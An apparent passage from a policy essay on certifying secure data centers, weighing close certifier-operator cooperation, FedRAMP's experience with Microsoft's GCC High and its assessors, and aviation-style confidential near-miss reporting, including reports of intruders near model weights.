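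### What close cooperation offers

Many officials would object that a certifier who keeps too much distance from operators learns too little about them. An operator's engineers know which alarms they ignore and which repairs they keep postponing, and they are more likely to tell an inspector they know. The European auditors praised the close cooperation between Irish customs and certified traders, and the requirement that traders report any change that could affect their status. FedRAMP's reviewers might have understood GCC High sooner if Microsoft's engineers had worked more openly with them.

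FedRAMP encouraged outside assessors to tell it in confidence about problems they didn't want to raise with the companies paying them. A former reviewer says that two assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, privately admitted to FedRAMP that they couldn't get the information they needed from Microsoft. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and doesn't consider its talks with FedRAMP a back channel. GSA says assessors should put such problems in their formal findings. If the former reviewer is right, FedRAMP received a useful warning that agencies reading only the official assessment didn't see.

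A certifier can keep much of the benefit of working closely with operators by separating the people who advise an operator from those who judge it. Advisers could visit often and help fix problems, while a different team, assigned at random, decided whether the site passed. Operators' engineers could also comment on the standard, as long as the certifier published their comments and made the final decision itself.

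Aviation offers a model for candid reporting. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. Data center staff could report near misses to a similar body with no power over certificates. But a report of an intruder near the weights couldn't stay anonymous, because the developer would have to act on it at once. Operators would need the promise of a smaller penalty to report an intruder.
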